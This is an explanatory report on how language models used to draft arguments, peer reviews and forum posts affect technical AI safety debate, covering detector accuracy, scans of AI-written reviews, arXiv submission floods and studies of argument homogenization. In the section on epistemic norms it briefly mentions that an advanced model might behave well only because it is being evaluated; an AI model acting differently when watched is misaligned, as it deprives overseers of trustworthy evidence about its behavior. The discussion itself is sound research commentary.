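# How language models used to write arguments and reviews affect technical AI safety debate

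## What is LLM-mediated argument, and where do AI safety researchers argue?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. In LLM-mediated argument, a person has an LLM do some of the drafting, editing, criticizing or replying. Technical AI safety is the research field that looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Its researchers argue in forum posts, papers, peer reviews and replies to reviews, and some now use LLMs to write these.

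In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* defined its subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages for one of them. One example was the short replies that Gmail suggests under an email. The definition excludes a private conversation with a chatbot because only one person is involved. A researcher who asks Claude whether a safety technique works is therefore engaged in LLM-mediated argument only after sharing the answer with other people, for example by pasting it into a comment thread.

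### Forms of mediation

Hancock and colleagues distinguished the magnitude of a system's changes from its autonomy, or how far it works without the sender's supervision. Both increase roughly from top to bottom in the table below. Several of its examples come from the policies of two forums where safety researchers write, LessWrong and the EA Forum (2026).

| What the model does | Example | What the person still supplies |
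|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar | A non-native English speaker asks for a list of errors and fixes them | The argument and nearly all the wording |
| Rewrites | The model rephrases several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs | The argument and a first version |
| Drafts from notes | A researcher dictates a rough version, the model writes it up, the researcher edits | The main ideas and a final check |
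| Supplies objections | An author asks for criticism of a draft and revises it | The wording, and a choice among the objections |
| Writes a whole review or reply | A user feeds in a popular post and publishes the reply that comes back | The request, perhaps a read-through |
| Posts as an agent | Software writes and publishes with little supervision | An initial instruction |

The order in the table is only approximate. Xexéo (2026) argues in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that no single scale can capture AI involvement, because how a text was produced and how carefully someone reviewed it are separate matters. For example, one person may check every line of a model's draft, while another may write every sentence alone but take the whole idea from a chatbot.

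Most classifications leave out that last case. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), which a group of scholarly publishers drew up, lists nine uses of AI in manuscripts. It separates language correction from drafting and counts heavy rewriting as drafting. None of the nine covers a model that supplies the objections. LessWrong likewise counts a text as human if a person wrote the words, even if a model helped to develop the arguments. One LessWrong commenter objected that it was far more important to know about help with the facts and arguments than to know who produced the wording. The commenter has a point if the question is whether views are growing alike, because people could take all their objections from the same model and software that inspects wording would not detect it.

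LessWrong's moderators warn that a model asked to "edit" a text often adds qualifiers and swaps vocabulary in ways that change the meaning, and that authors tend not to notice. Drafting from notes raises the same problem on a larger scale, and experienced users disagree about how well it works. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability (the inner workings of AI models), wrote on LessWrong that he often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits the result until he is happy. He named four of his posts written with substantial help from this method. All four scored zero on the site's detector, which estimates whether a language model wrote or edited a text, and a moderator thought they were fine. Another user praised a similar method two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, but later reported that the cleaned-up drafts were "basically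 useless" to other readers and that almost every sentence had to go. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which had left too much unexplained, rather than the model. These two anecdotes don't show how common either experience is.

Agents are the newest form of LLM-mediated argument. LessWrong's editor now lets an AI agent insert text into a draft, leave comments and suggest changes. LLMs do more at *Mirror*, an interpretability journal where they conduct the research and write all of it up, which makes it hard to say on whose behalf they are arguing. The organizers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue for the field, have drawn attention to *Mirror*.

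### Where the arguments take place

Much of the debate happens on three public forums. LessWrong began as a site about human reasoning and became a main meeting place for people worried about advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for specialists in alignment, the problem of making a system's goals and behavior acceptable to people even in adverse conditions. The EA Forum belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among its main causes. Readers comment and vote on all three. Moderators screen newcomers, but posts don't need an expert referee's approval before others can reply.

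Longer work usually appears as a preprint, a paper posted online before or without peer review, most often on the server arXiv. AI companies and research organizations also publish their own technical reports. The Alignment Journal's organizers group these preprints and reports with forum posts as informally reviewed research. In their view, such research spreads extremely fast and a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often gets no deep expert review.

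Formal publication in machine learning happens mostly at conferences, which have the standing that journals have in other sciences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, identifies the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, as hosting most peer-reviewed technical safety work. Safety papers there go through the same review system as other papers, so findings about LLM use in conference review are indirectly relevant to safety.

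The Alignment Journal is meant to fill the gap between forums and conferences. It began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its organizers intend to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 a paper, print a reviewer's assessment beside each article, and let authors and reviewers use LLMs freely. They think that conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability, that traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in alignment, and that feedback on the forums is uneven. The organizers have a reason to criticize the alternatives, but their complaint about the forums is plausible because sites that rely on volunteers are likely to have uneven feedback.

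In conference peer review, authors submit a paper, which at ICLR must be anonymous, and several other researchers review it. NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge whether the work is technically sound, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant and original the work is. Each reviewer writes a report and gives scores. The authors answer in a rebuttal, and ICML then allows one follow-up from the reviewer and one from the authors, with a limit of 5,000 characters on each contribution. An area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees the paper, weighs the exchange and recommends acceptance or rejection. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the area chairs' judgment largely determines the conference program. The NeurIPS (2026) calendar gave reviewers four weeks for their reports and authors five days for their rebuttals, so it is easy to see why they might be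 tempted to have a model do some of the writing. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores before and after rebuttal across two years of ICLR, which can't be done for forum debates because they have no equivalent score.

### Why this field may be sensitive to the quality of argument

Technical AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The estimate is one person's count from a list of known organizations, and the author acknowledged to a commenter that the search had missed some. Even if the true figure were double, a few dozen people drafting in the same way could change how a forum's posts read.

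The field is also young and borrows from machine learning, philosophy, decision theory and game theory. The Alignment Journal's organizers see few settled methodological conventions in it and doubt that integrity checks built for clinical trials or standard benchmarks would work for it. Readers have to judge the reasoning itself more often than in a mature science, where they can check whether a study followed the accepted procedure.

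Many of the central claims are also hard to test directly. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem because researchers must justify, to very high confidence, that an unacceptable failure will not occur, and a good average score does not establish that. Researchers cannot ethically run a system until it fails if the failure could be catastrophic, and an advanced model might behave well only because it is being evaluated. Navaie also coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central result. The study is very small and had only one coder, and its 95% confidence interval allows the true rate of papers citing such checks to be as high as 27.8%. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations, but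 this does not replace outside checks, and without those a reader has to rely on the argument.

Some parts of the field are much less exposed to weak or borrowed reasoning, because software can verify a formal proof and another team can repeat an experiment on a model whose weights are public. Such reasoning does more damage where neither check is possible, as with claims about how future systems will behave or which line of research should take priority over the next few years.

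The Alignment Journal's organizers call alignment researchers "heavy AI users already". A LessWrong commenter presumed that LLMs did a large share of the work behind a recent piece of empirical safety research on the site, and thought this was totally fine. Neither source provides a measurement. For researchers in general, *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) surveyed 816 people and found that 81% used LLMs in their work, though that figure is now two years old and probably low. Safety researchers also have a reason for care that chemists don't, because the model that helps with a draft may be the system the draft discusses, and its maker may have a stake in the argument.

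### Three worries and an opposing hope

Critics fear that views will grow alike, that agreement will look stronger than it is, and that debate will disappear under too much text.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of wording, arguments or criticisms across a group of texts. In an EA Forum post, *AI should not be used for research writing tasks*, someone inside the field reports a radical decline in original research proposals and blames "groupthink" caused by LLMs. The evidence is a personal impression. The proposals concern transparency, accountability, fairness and accuracy, which were popular subjects long before ChatGPT, so fashion or funding might explain the pattern equally well.

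Inflated agreement is harder to see than the loss of ideas through homogenization, and it distorts how much weight people give to the ideas they have. Suppose eight commenters raise the same objection to a paper. If they reached it separately, the objection probably has some force. If each of them asked the same model what was wrong with the paper, their comments may be worth little more than one, and readers of the thread can't tell which happened.

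Flooding happens when a community receives more text than its readers, reviewers or moderators can check. Cohen (2026), the director of the social-science preprint server SocArXiv, reports that the server turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to relieve its moderators. The rejected subjects included theories about the future of AI, which are close to what safety forums publish. An EA Forum moderator describes seeing many posts that look like good posts but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. Such a post takes up most of the reading time that a good one would, because people have to read it to discover how little it contains.

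Some hope that models will also improve criticism and let more people take part. The Alignment Journal's organizers recount that AAAI, another large AI conference, gave every paper in full review for its 2026 meeting a clearly labeled AI review. Survey respondents rated these reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, but only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. *LLMs as Research Tools* found that junior researchers and non-native English speakers reported using models more and benefiting more from them. These benefits are self-reported but plausible, since a model could help a student who has good ideas but imperfect English and no senior colleague to read a draft.

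The hope and the worries often concern the same use of a model. A newcomer who asks a model for objections before posting will probably post a better argument, but it may be the same argument that everyone else who asked has posted.

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from outside AI safety, mainly from studies of machine-learning peer review, public opinion writing and political persuasion. Peer review is the closest of these to AI safety debate because safety papers go through it. Experiments on opinion essays or political messages involve different writers and readers, so their results are less certain to apply to technical disputes among specialists. The evidence from the safety forums consists of written policies, moderators' reports and a few documented episodes, and the evidence from the Alignment Journal is so far mostly plans.

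## How much of the writing is done by models, and can readers keep up?

Nearly all estimates of how much text LLMs write come from detectors. The best detectors are now accurate on text written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but they perform poorly on a person's text that a model has polished. This is a serious weakness because polishing is common. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites ChatGPT usage data in which nearly two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change text the user had supplied.

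### How detectors work

Some detectors need no training on labeled examples. They run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is, given the words before it. After "the authors should compare their method with stronger", for instance, a model will give "baselines" a high probability. LLMs tend to produce predictable text, so a passage with few surprises looks more like machine writing. The simplest detector of this kind, LogLikelihood, takes an average over all N words of the text:

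score = (1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the actual wording is more probable than close alternatives, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it.

The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers. Their makers collect a very large number of human texts, have LLMs write counterparts, and train a network to tell the two sets apart. Both products label texts as "AI", "Mixed" or "Human".

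A false positive is a human text that the detector flags as AI-written. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but lets more AI-written text through.

Polished text is hard to classify partly because the person chose the content and the model chose some of the words, so the right answer depends on what the reader wants to know. Editing by a model also changes style differently than generation does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared texts on 14 measures of style and found that generated text differed from human text mainly in how varied and unpredictable its words were, while editing mostly changed the share of words that carry content. A detector designed to pick up faint traces of generated style may therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

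Professional editing causes similar problems for detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts before and after professional editing. The false positive rates on human text ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. The detectors therefore partly measure how polished the English is, which puts non-native speakers who pay for help with a paper at risk of being wrongly flagged.

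### How often they are wrong

Saha and colleagues ran the most relevant test, because it used peer reviews. They took 3,499 reviews from 2013 to 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and had several LLMs write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input. The full set contained 50,156 reviews. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each of five detectors labeled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

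| Detector | Model wrote it from the paper | Model expanded a person's main points | Person wrote it, model polished it | Person wrote it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

LogLikelihood and Binoculars rarely flag human-written reviews as AI, but they miss most AI-written ones. The two commercial products are far better, but they still label about one in 30 polished reviews as AI, and conferences with a polishing-only rule explicitly allow such reviews. The figures may also overstate the products' accuracy, since the old reviews are public and could have been in their training data. Newer software probably hasn't solved the problem, because the detectors introduced in *SnapJudge* (2026) flagged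 none of the human reviews in the same test set but frequently labeled the polished ones as AI.

Reviewers can get into trouble without meaning to. Saha and colleagues found that a model asked to polish a review sometimes added new criticisms, especially if the reviewer attached the paper, forgot to tell the model to preserve the content, or set a generous word limit. Pangram labeled around 20% of such reviews "AI". Dishonest reviewers, meanwhile, can make machine-written reviews harder to detect. After a commercial "humanizer" paraphrased the machine-written reviews, the three open-source detectors caught none of them and Pangram labeled only 44.6% "AI", although it called most of the rest "Mixed".

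Even a small error rate produces many false flags at a large conference. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Suppose a conference with 75,000 reviews allows polishing, reviewers have a model polish 15,000 of them and write the rest by hand, and nobody breaks the rules. At an error rate of 3.1%, Pangram would falsely flag 465 of the polished reviews. The company puts its error rate on purely human text at one in 10,000, which would add six false flags among the other 60,000.

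Suppose that 1,000 of those 60,000 reviews were written entirely by a model. Pangram would catch about 970 of them, but about a third of all the reviews it flagged would be false positives. If a model had written 15,000, that share would fall to about 3%, because there would be many more model-written reviews to find. Pangram would wrongly flag roughly 470 reviews in either case. A conference could accept that many errors when estimating how many reviews models wrote, but not when deciding which reviewers to punish.

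These rates apply to short texts. A typical review in the test was about 350 words long, which Pangram mostly handles as one block, while a paper or a long forum post contains many blocks. If errors occurred at random across blocks, Pangram would almost never flag half the blocks in a polished paper. But a writer whose style triggers the detector in one paragraph may well trigger it in the next, and Saha and colleagues had no data on how often that happens.

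### What the scans have found

The best-known figure comes from Pangram's November 2025 scan of the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), writing for the company in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement. Authors seem to have relied on models less than reviewers did, as only 9% of the submitted papers were more than half AI text. As a check, Pangram ran the same software on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it labeled none fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited. This suggests that the software rarely mislabels purely human reviews, but the check can't show how often it mislabels human reviews polished with AI, because hardly any would have existed in 2022.

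Saha and colleagues think the 21% is probably too high as a measure of fully AI-generated reviews. Even if every ICLR review had been written by a person and polished by a model, a 3% error rate would account for only three of the 21 percentage points. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes are a bigger source of error, since Pangram labels more than 90% of those "AI" too. The 21% is therefore a decent estimate of how many reviews got most of their wording from a model. The share of reviewers who had no opinion of their own must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

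Other detectors give very different totals. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) ran MELD and GigaCheck on 415,248 conference and journal reviews written since 2023. MELD flagged 37% of the reviews as LLM-written and GigaCheck flagged 14%, with 12.2% flagged by both. Tests on reviews of known origin explain some of the gap. MELD flagged 39.5% of polished human reviews, compared with 7.7% for GigaCheck, but GigaCheck missed about a third of the reviews that a model had written outright.

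*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. Ten percent showed significant signs of AI authorship, but many of the sampled pages were old. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Pew's samples go back to January 2021, when the detection software already flagged about 1% of .com pages. Some of those may have been early machine-written spam, but most were probably mistakes, which suggests a far higher false-positive rate on ordinary web pages than the one in 10,000 that Pangram reports for its main product. An error of that size hardly affects a finding of 10%. By 2026 the share of .com pages flagged was about ten times that of .edu pages, so university sites, at least, were still mostly written by people.

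Pangram has also scanned about a million social media posts that users of its browser extension came across between April and June 2026, drawing on users who agreed to share their results. Among posts of more than 250 words, The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives fully AI-generated shares of 41% for LinkedIn, 31% for Medium, 29% for X, 13% for Reddit and 10% for Substack. Only on Substack was the share higher for shorter posts, at 12%. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media, in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that these figures were probably lower bounds, because people who install a detector are likely to avoid AI text. That's plausible, but they may also browse unusual parts of each site.

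Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits when AI text looks common. Saha and colleagues, who don't sell the software, found it the best of the five detectors they tested. But the ICLR scan, the social media scan and Pew's study all used Pangram's software (Pew used a free version called Open Pangram), so their agreement that AI text is common is less independent than it looks.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable scan of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. Substack is perhaps the nearest substitute, since some AI safety writers also publish there, but the 10% figure for Substack covers newsletters on every subject. In *LLM Style Slop is Absolutely Everywhere*, a LessWrong user reports noticing at least four posts on the site in 2026 that read as though a model had written them. This is one reader's impression, and the user admits they could be wrong about any individual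 post.

### More papers than reviewers can handle

Whatever the exact share written by models, the amount of text has grown quickly. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (ICML, 2026), almost four times as many.

LLMs are only part of the reason submissions have grown. Machine learning was booming long before they could write a paper. By the figures in the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, the conference's submissions grew about 26% a year from 1,037 in 2015 until 2023. But after reaching 12,107 in 2025, they doubled in a single year, which more researchers and more money could hardly have caused on their own. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", many papers by the same people with small variations on one theme, and think that generative AI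 has made the problem worse.

ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four each. In the blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, one area chair describes having to oversee 16 papers, substantially more than in any previous year, and finding it hard to fit them around a job.

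The preprint server arXiv does not referee submissions, but volunteer moderators check that they meet its standards. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. arXiv explained that LLMs had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write" (quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*). The rule matters more to AI safety than to most of computer science, because an argument about how future systems might behave, or about which research to prioritize, often has no new experiment in it and is likely to count as a position paper.

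Submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once, and called the limits a stopgap.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years, so the cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by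 taking turns submitting.

Rejections and moderators' hours may be better measures of the cap's effect than total submissions, however. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) of 404 Media that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If he is right, the cap could reduce moderators' workload even as more people submit one or two papers each.

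Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the free time of arXiv's volunteers, just when AI tools let a careful researcher get from question to result in days. Rejected papers also count toward the limit, so an honest author can lose half a month's allowance to one moderator's decision. Avasthi disclosed having "ranted to Claude", which organized the complaints into a blog post that Avasthi then argued with and revised. The post is a clear example of LLM-mediated argument, and a difficult case for anyone who would treat all such text as slop.

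### Why checking costs more than writing

LLMs have made text much faster to write but not much faster to judge. Suppose a decent forum post used to take ten hours to write and takes a moderator 20 minutes to assess. A moderator with five hours a week can assess 15 posts, which used to take other people 150 hours to write. If a model cuts the writing time to 15 minutes per post, one person can produce 15 posts in under four hours and take up all of the moderator's time for the week.

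Finding each good post also takes longer. Suppose ten of the 15 weekly posts were worth publishing, so that the moderator spent half an hour for each good one. If 90 weak posts now arrive as well, finding the same ten good posts takes 35 hours of checking, or three and a half hours each. Writing a post no longer takes the ten hours of work that used to discourage people who had little to say.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of software developers, describes the same pattern in code. Slop is superficially competent and takes far less effort to produce than to check, and contributors who skip the checking leave it to reviewers and maintainers. On arXiv, moderators could once use fluent prose as a rough sign of a serious paper. Data & Society, a research institute, points out that they now have to weigh the argument itself, which is slower and was never a preprint server's job.

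Not everyone has to read every post, because a forum can use votes and reputations to decide which ones get attention, and software can do some of the sorting. Both methods help established writers more than newcomers, whose posts somebody still has to read first.

LessWrong already relies heavily on software to screen for LLM writing. When a user complained that the site's rules would discourage AI-assisted research, a moderator pointed to the public list of rejected posts and asked whether unmarked LLM text would improve the site. The user searched the list, found around 12 manual rejections for LLM writing in six months, against 507 accepted posts in February alone, and concluded that such rejections were rare. But the user also noted that most rejections under the rule were automated, and the 12 don't include those. Neither kind of rejection is fully counted in the exchange. Still, the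 exchange suggests that moderators would have much more to read without the detector. Relying on it also means that when it misjudges polished text, the forum may accept or reject the wrong posts.

### Suspicion among readers

Readers who can't check everything start to guess which texts a model wrote. In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) studied 25 million comments posted on Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. They used an LLM to judge 7,500 possible accusations of AI use, then coded 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do. The share of accusations that used insulting labels such as "AI slop" grew more than tenfold over the period. Older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise, so people had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

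Miklian and Katsos also compared comments that drew an accusation with similar comments that didn't. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human writers were accused. They conclude that accusers are mostly policing who belongs, and that better detectors would not stop them. That conclusion is weaker than the finding, because accusers could be reacting to cues the study didn't measure, such as a vague argument or a brand-new account, and still be sincerely trying to spot machines.

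Most people are bad at spotting AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written personal profiles 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use LLMs for writing every day do much better, and can point to the phrases that gave the text away. Many readers of safety forums probably belong to that group, so the results from Hacker News and Reddit may overstate how often these readers wrongly accuse someone of using AI, though nobody has tested this.

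Writers who are falsely accused lose time and goodwill. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user who had to defend herself about a dozen times in five months, sometimes against harassment, after writing comments meant to help strangers. Silent suspicion may do more damage to a debate, because the writer never learns of it and can't reply. The LessWrong user who noticed four model-styled posts thought at least two were valuable, sincere and based on their authors' own ideas, but also wrote that readers with the same reaction would probably not engage with such work at all.

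## Do language models make arguments more alike?

Texts can converge in their wording, their structure or the arguments they make. Two critics of a safety proposal might raise the same objection in different words, or follow the same outline to opposite conclusions. Shared arguments damage a debate more than shared wording does, because some objections may never come up. Shared wording mostly makes the texts dull to read.

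### Wording, structure and arguments

Models differ from one another much more in wording than in content. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu et al., 2026) used 25 measures to compare how 18 models, most of them small, answered 279 open-ended questions. It scaled each measure so that 1 means two different models' answers are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 means they are no more alike than answers paired at random. Similarity in overall meaning scored 0.905, compared with 0.341 for overlap in phrases and 0.115 for how answers opened.

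Rewriting by a language model can also make essays more alike in structure but more varied in some of their content. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite 1,375 student essays and another score the results. After a plain request to improve each essay, nearly all of them connected their paragraphs equally well. The weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. Yet the essays varied more than before in how many viewpoints they covered and how well they combined them. The depth of their arguments became more uniform under the plain request, but more varied when the researchers asked for counterarguments and a stronger argument structure.

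Most studies of content rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same open-ended requests and found that the average similarity of their answers ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair of models. They concluded that models independently arrive at much the same ideas.

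That conclusion went further than the measurements allowed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that two answers to the same question share a topic even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 0.8 similarity mark that the earlier study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so part of the effect survived. The critics also found plenty of repetition in their own data, where 80.5% of 750 model-written metaphors about time compared it to a river. But Jiang and colleagues had collected no answers from people, so they couldn't show that models vary less than people do. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison and found that answers from different models were more alike than answers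 from different people in every language it covered except Basque.

Whether newer models are converging further depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between 2023 and 2026 and found, using embeddings, that answers from different companies' models had grown more alike. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend in embeddings from 2024 to 2026, but the answers had grown less alike when matched sentence by sentence. The answers may increasingly share themes while differing in their details.

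### Argument collapse

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments themselves, and they had human essays on the same questions. Argument collapse is their name for the tendency of essays from different models to converge on a few main arguments and supporting reasons. The human essays came from two public series: 1,039 short responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* feature Room for Debate, and 448 longer responses in 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) supplied most of the 23,381 machine-written essays, under three conditions:

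- Question only: the model received the debate question and nothing else.
- Variety requested: the model wrote a set of essays with instructions to make them as different from one another as possible.
- Position given: the model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and supporting reasons from each essay and marked which ones substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and the model's labels matched each researcher's on 93% of the pairs.

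The central measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that no other argument in the group substantially matches. An argument is more likely to find a match in a big group than in a small one, so the researchers calculated the rate to expect in a random sample of m arguments from a group of n:

U_m = (1/n) × Σ C(n − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here d_i is the number of other arguments in the group that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Each term in the sum is the chance that argument i has no match among the other m − 1 arguments in the sample.

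Suppose that five essays answer a question and four of them share a main argument. If the sample includes all five, only the fifth essay is unique, so the unique rate is 1/5, or 20%. If the sample holds only two essays, each of the four has a one-in-four chance of being paired with the fifth and counting as unique, while the fifth is always unique. The rate then rises to (4 × 1/4 + 1)/5, or 40%, on average. Because the rate changes with sample size even when the essays are the same, a fair comparison needs equal sample sizes.

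The table gives the main results for the *New York Times* debates.

| | Human writers | Models, question only | Models, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45% to 82% within a single model's essays |
| Unique supporting reasons, among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| Essays taking a strong stance, in debates with two sides | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

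The gap in main arguments is very large, though the method probably widens it. In the question-only condition, the researchers drew several essays from each model but kept one representative argument per model, which leaves out any rarer arguments the model sometimes made. Editors also invited the human writers, presumably looking for people who would disagree, so a random group of commenters might repeat one another more.

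Still, the gap is too large and consistent for these choices to explain all of it. In the *Boston Review* forums, 78.6% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% for models, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. Memorization of old debates doesn't explain the gap either. In the six forums that appeared between May 2025 and February 2026, after at least one model's training data ended, the rates were 84.0% for humans and 35.6% for models.

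One *New York Times* debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models concluded that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers took roughly that view. Others argued that ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred. Sensible answers like this one were typical of the models. Across the *New York Times* debates, 77% of their main arguments matched one that a human writer had made.

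The result for supporting reasons rests on only 16 debates, because the comparison needed at least three people and all five models to share a main argument. Human writers tended to cite particular cases, such as the inadequate flood protection that Hurricane Sandy exposed, while models tended to use general principles and phrases like "research indicates". Even when a single model wrote from the perspectives of different people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique.

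The models also followed a more fixed structure. They usually opened with a thesis, gave some support and ended with a proposal. In the *New York Times* debates, they followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human writers. This finding is less certain than the others because the software that labeled each paragraph's role fully matched the researchers' agreed labels only about half the time.

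### What asking for variety recovers

Asking a model for varied essays produced more varied arguments. The share of unique main arguments within a single model's essays ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini, with Gemini above the human figure. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that prompting reliably increased the measured variety of metaphors. Rarer comparisons, such as time as a pickpocket or a glacier, appeared even with an ordinary prompt, so a model did not need retraining to produce them.

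But the extra arguments were often not ones people had made. Each model recovered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments in the *New York Times* debates. Pooling the output of all five models raised this to 73.9%, mostly by adding the easier ones. The pool included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The missing arguments tended to involve a specific example, a narrow proposal or a writer's own framing of the question. In the cleanliness debate, four of the five models generated an argument for better education about hand washing, but only one generated the argument about religious purification.

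Recovering half may be better than it sounds, because a second panel of human writers would miss some arguments too. Kim and colleagues had no second panel for comparison, but only about 35% of human main arguments matched one from the few other people in the same debate. If two panels overlapped only as much as members of the same panel do, a second panel would recover roughly a third of the first panel's arguments, less than a single model did. Two panels might well overlap more than that, since editors probably chose the members of each to cover a range of views. The models also offered many arguments that none of the human writers had made. Some of these may be good, since a panel of only about five writers would leave plenty of reasonable arguments unsaid.

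### Why models converge

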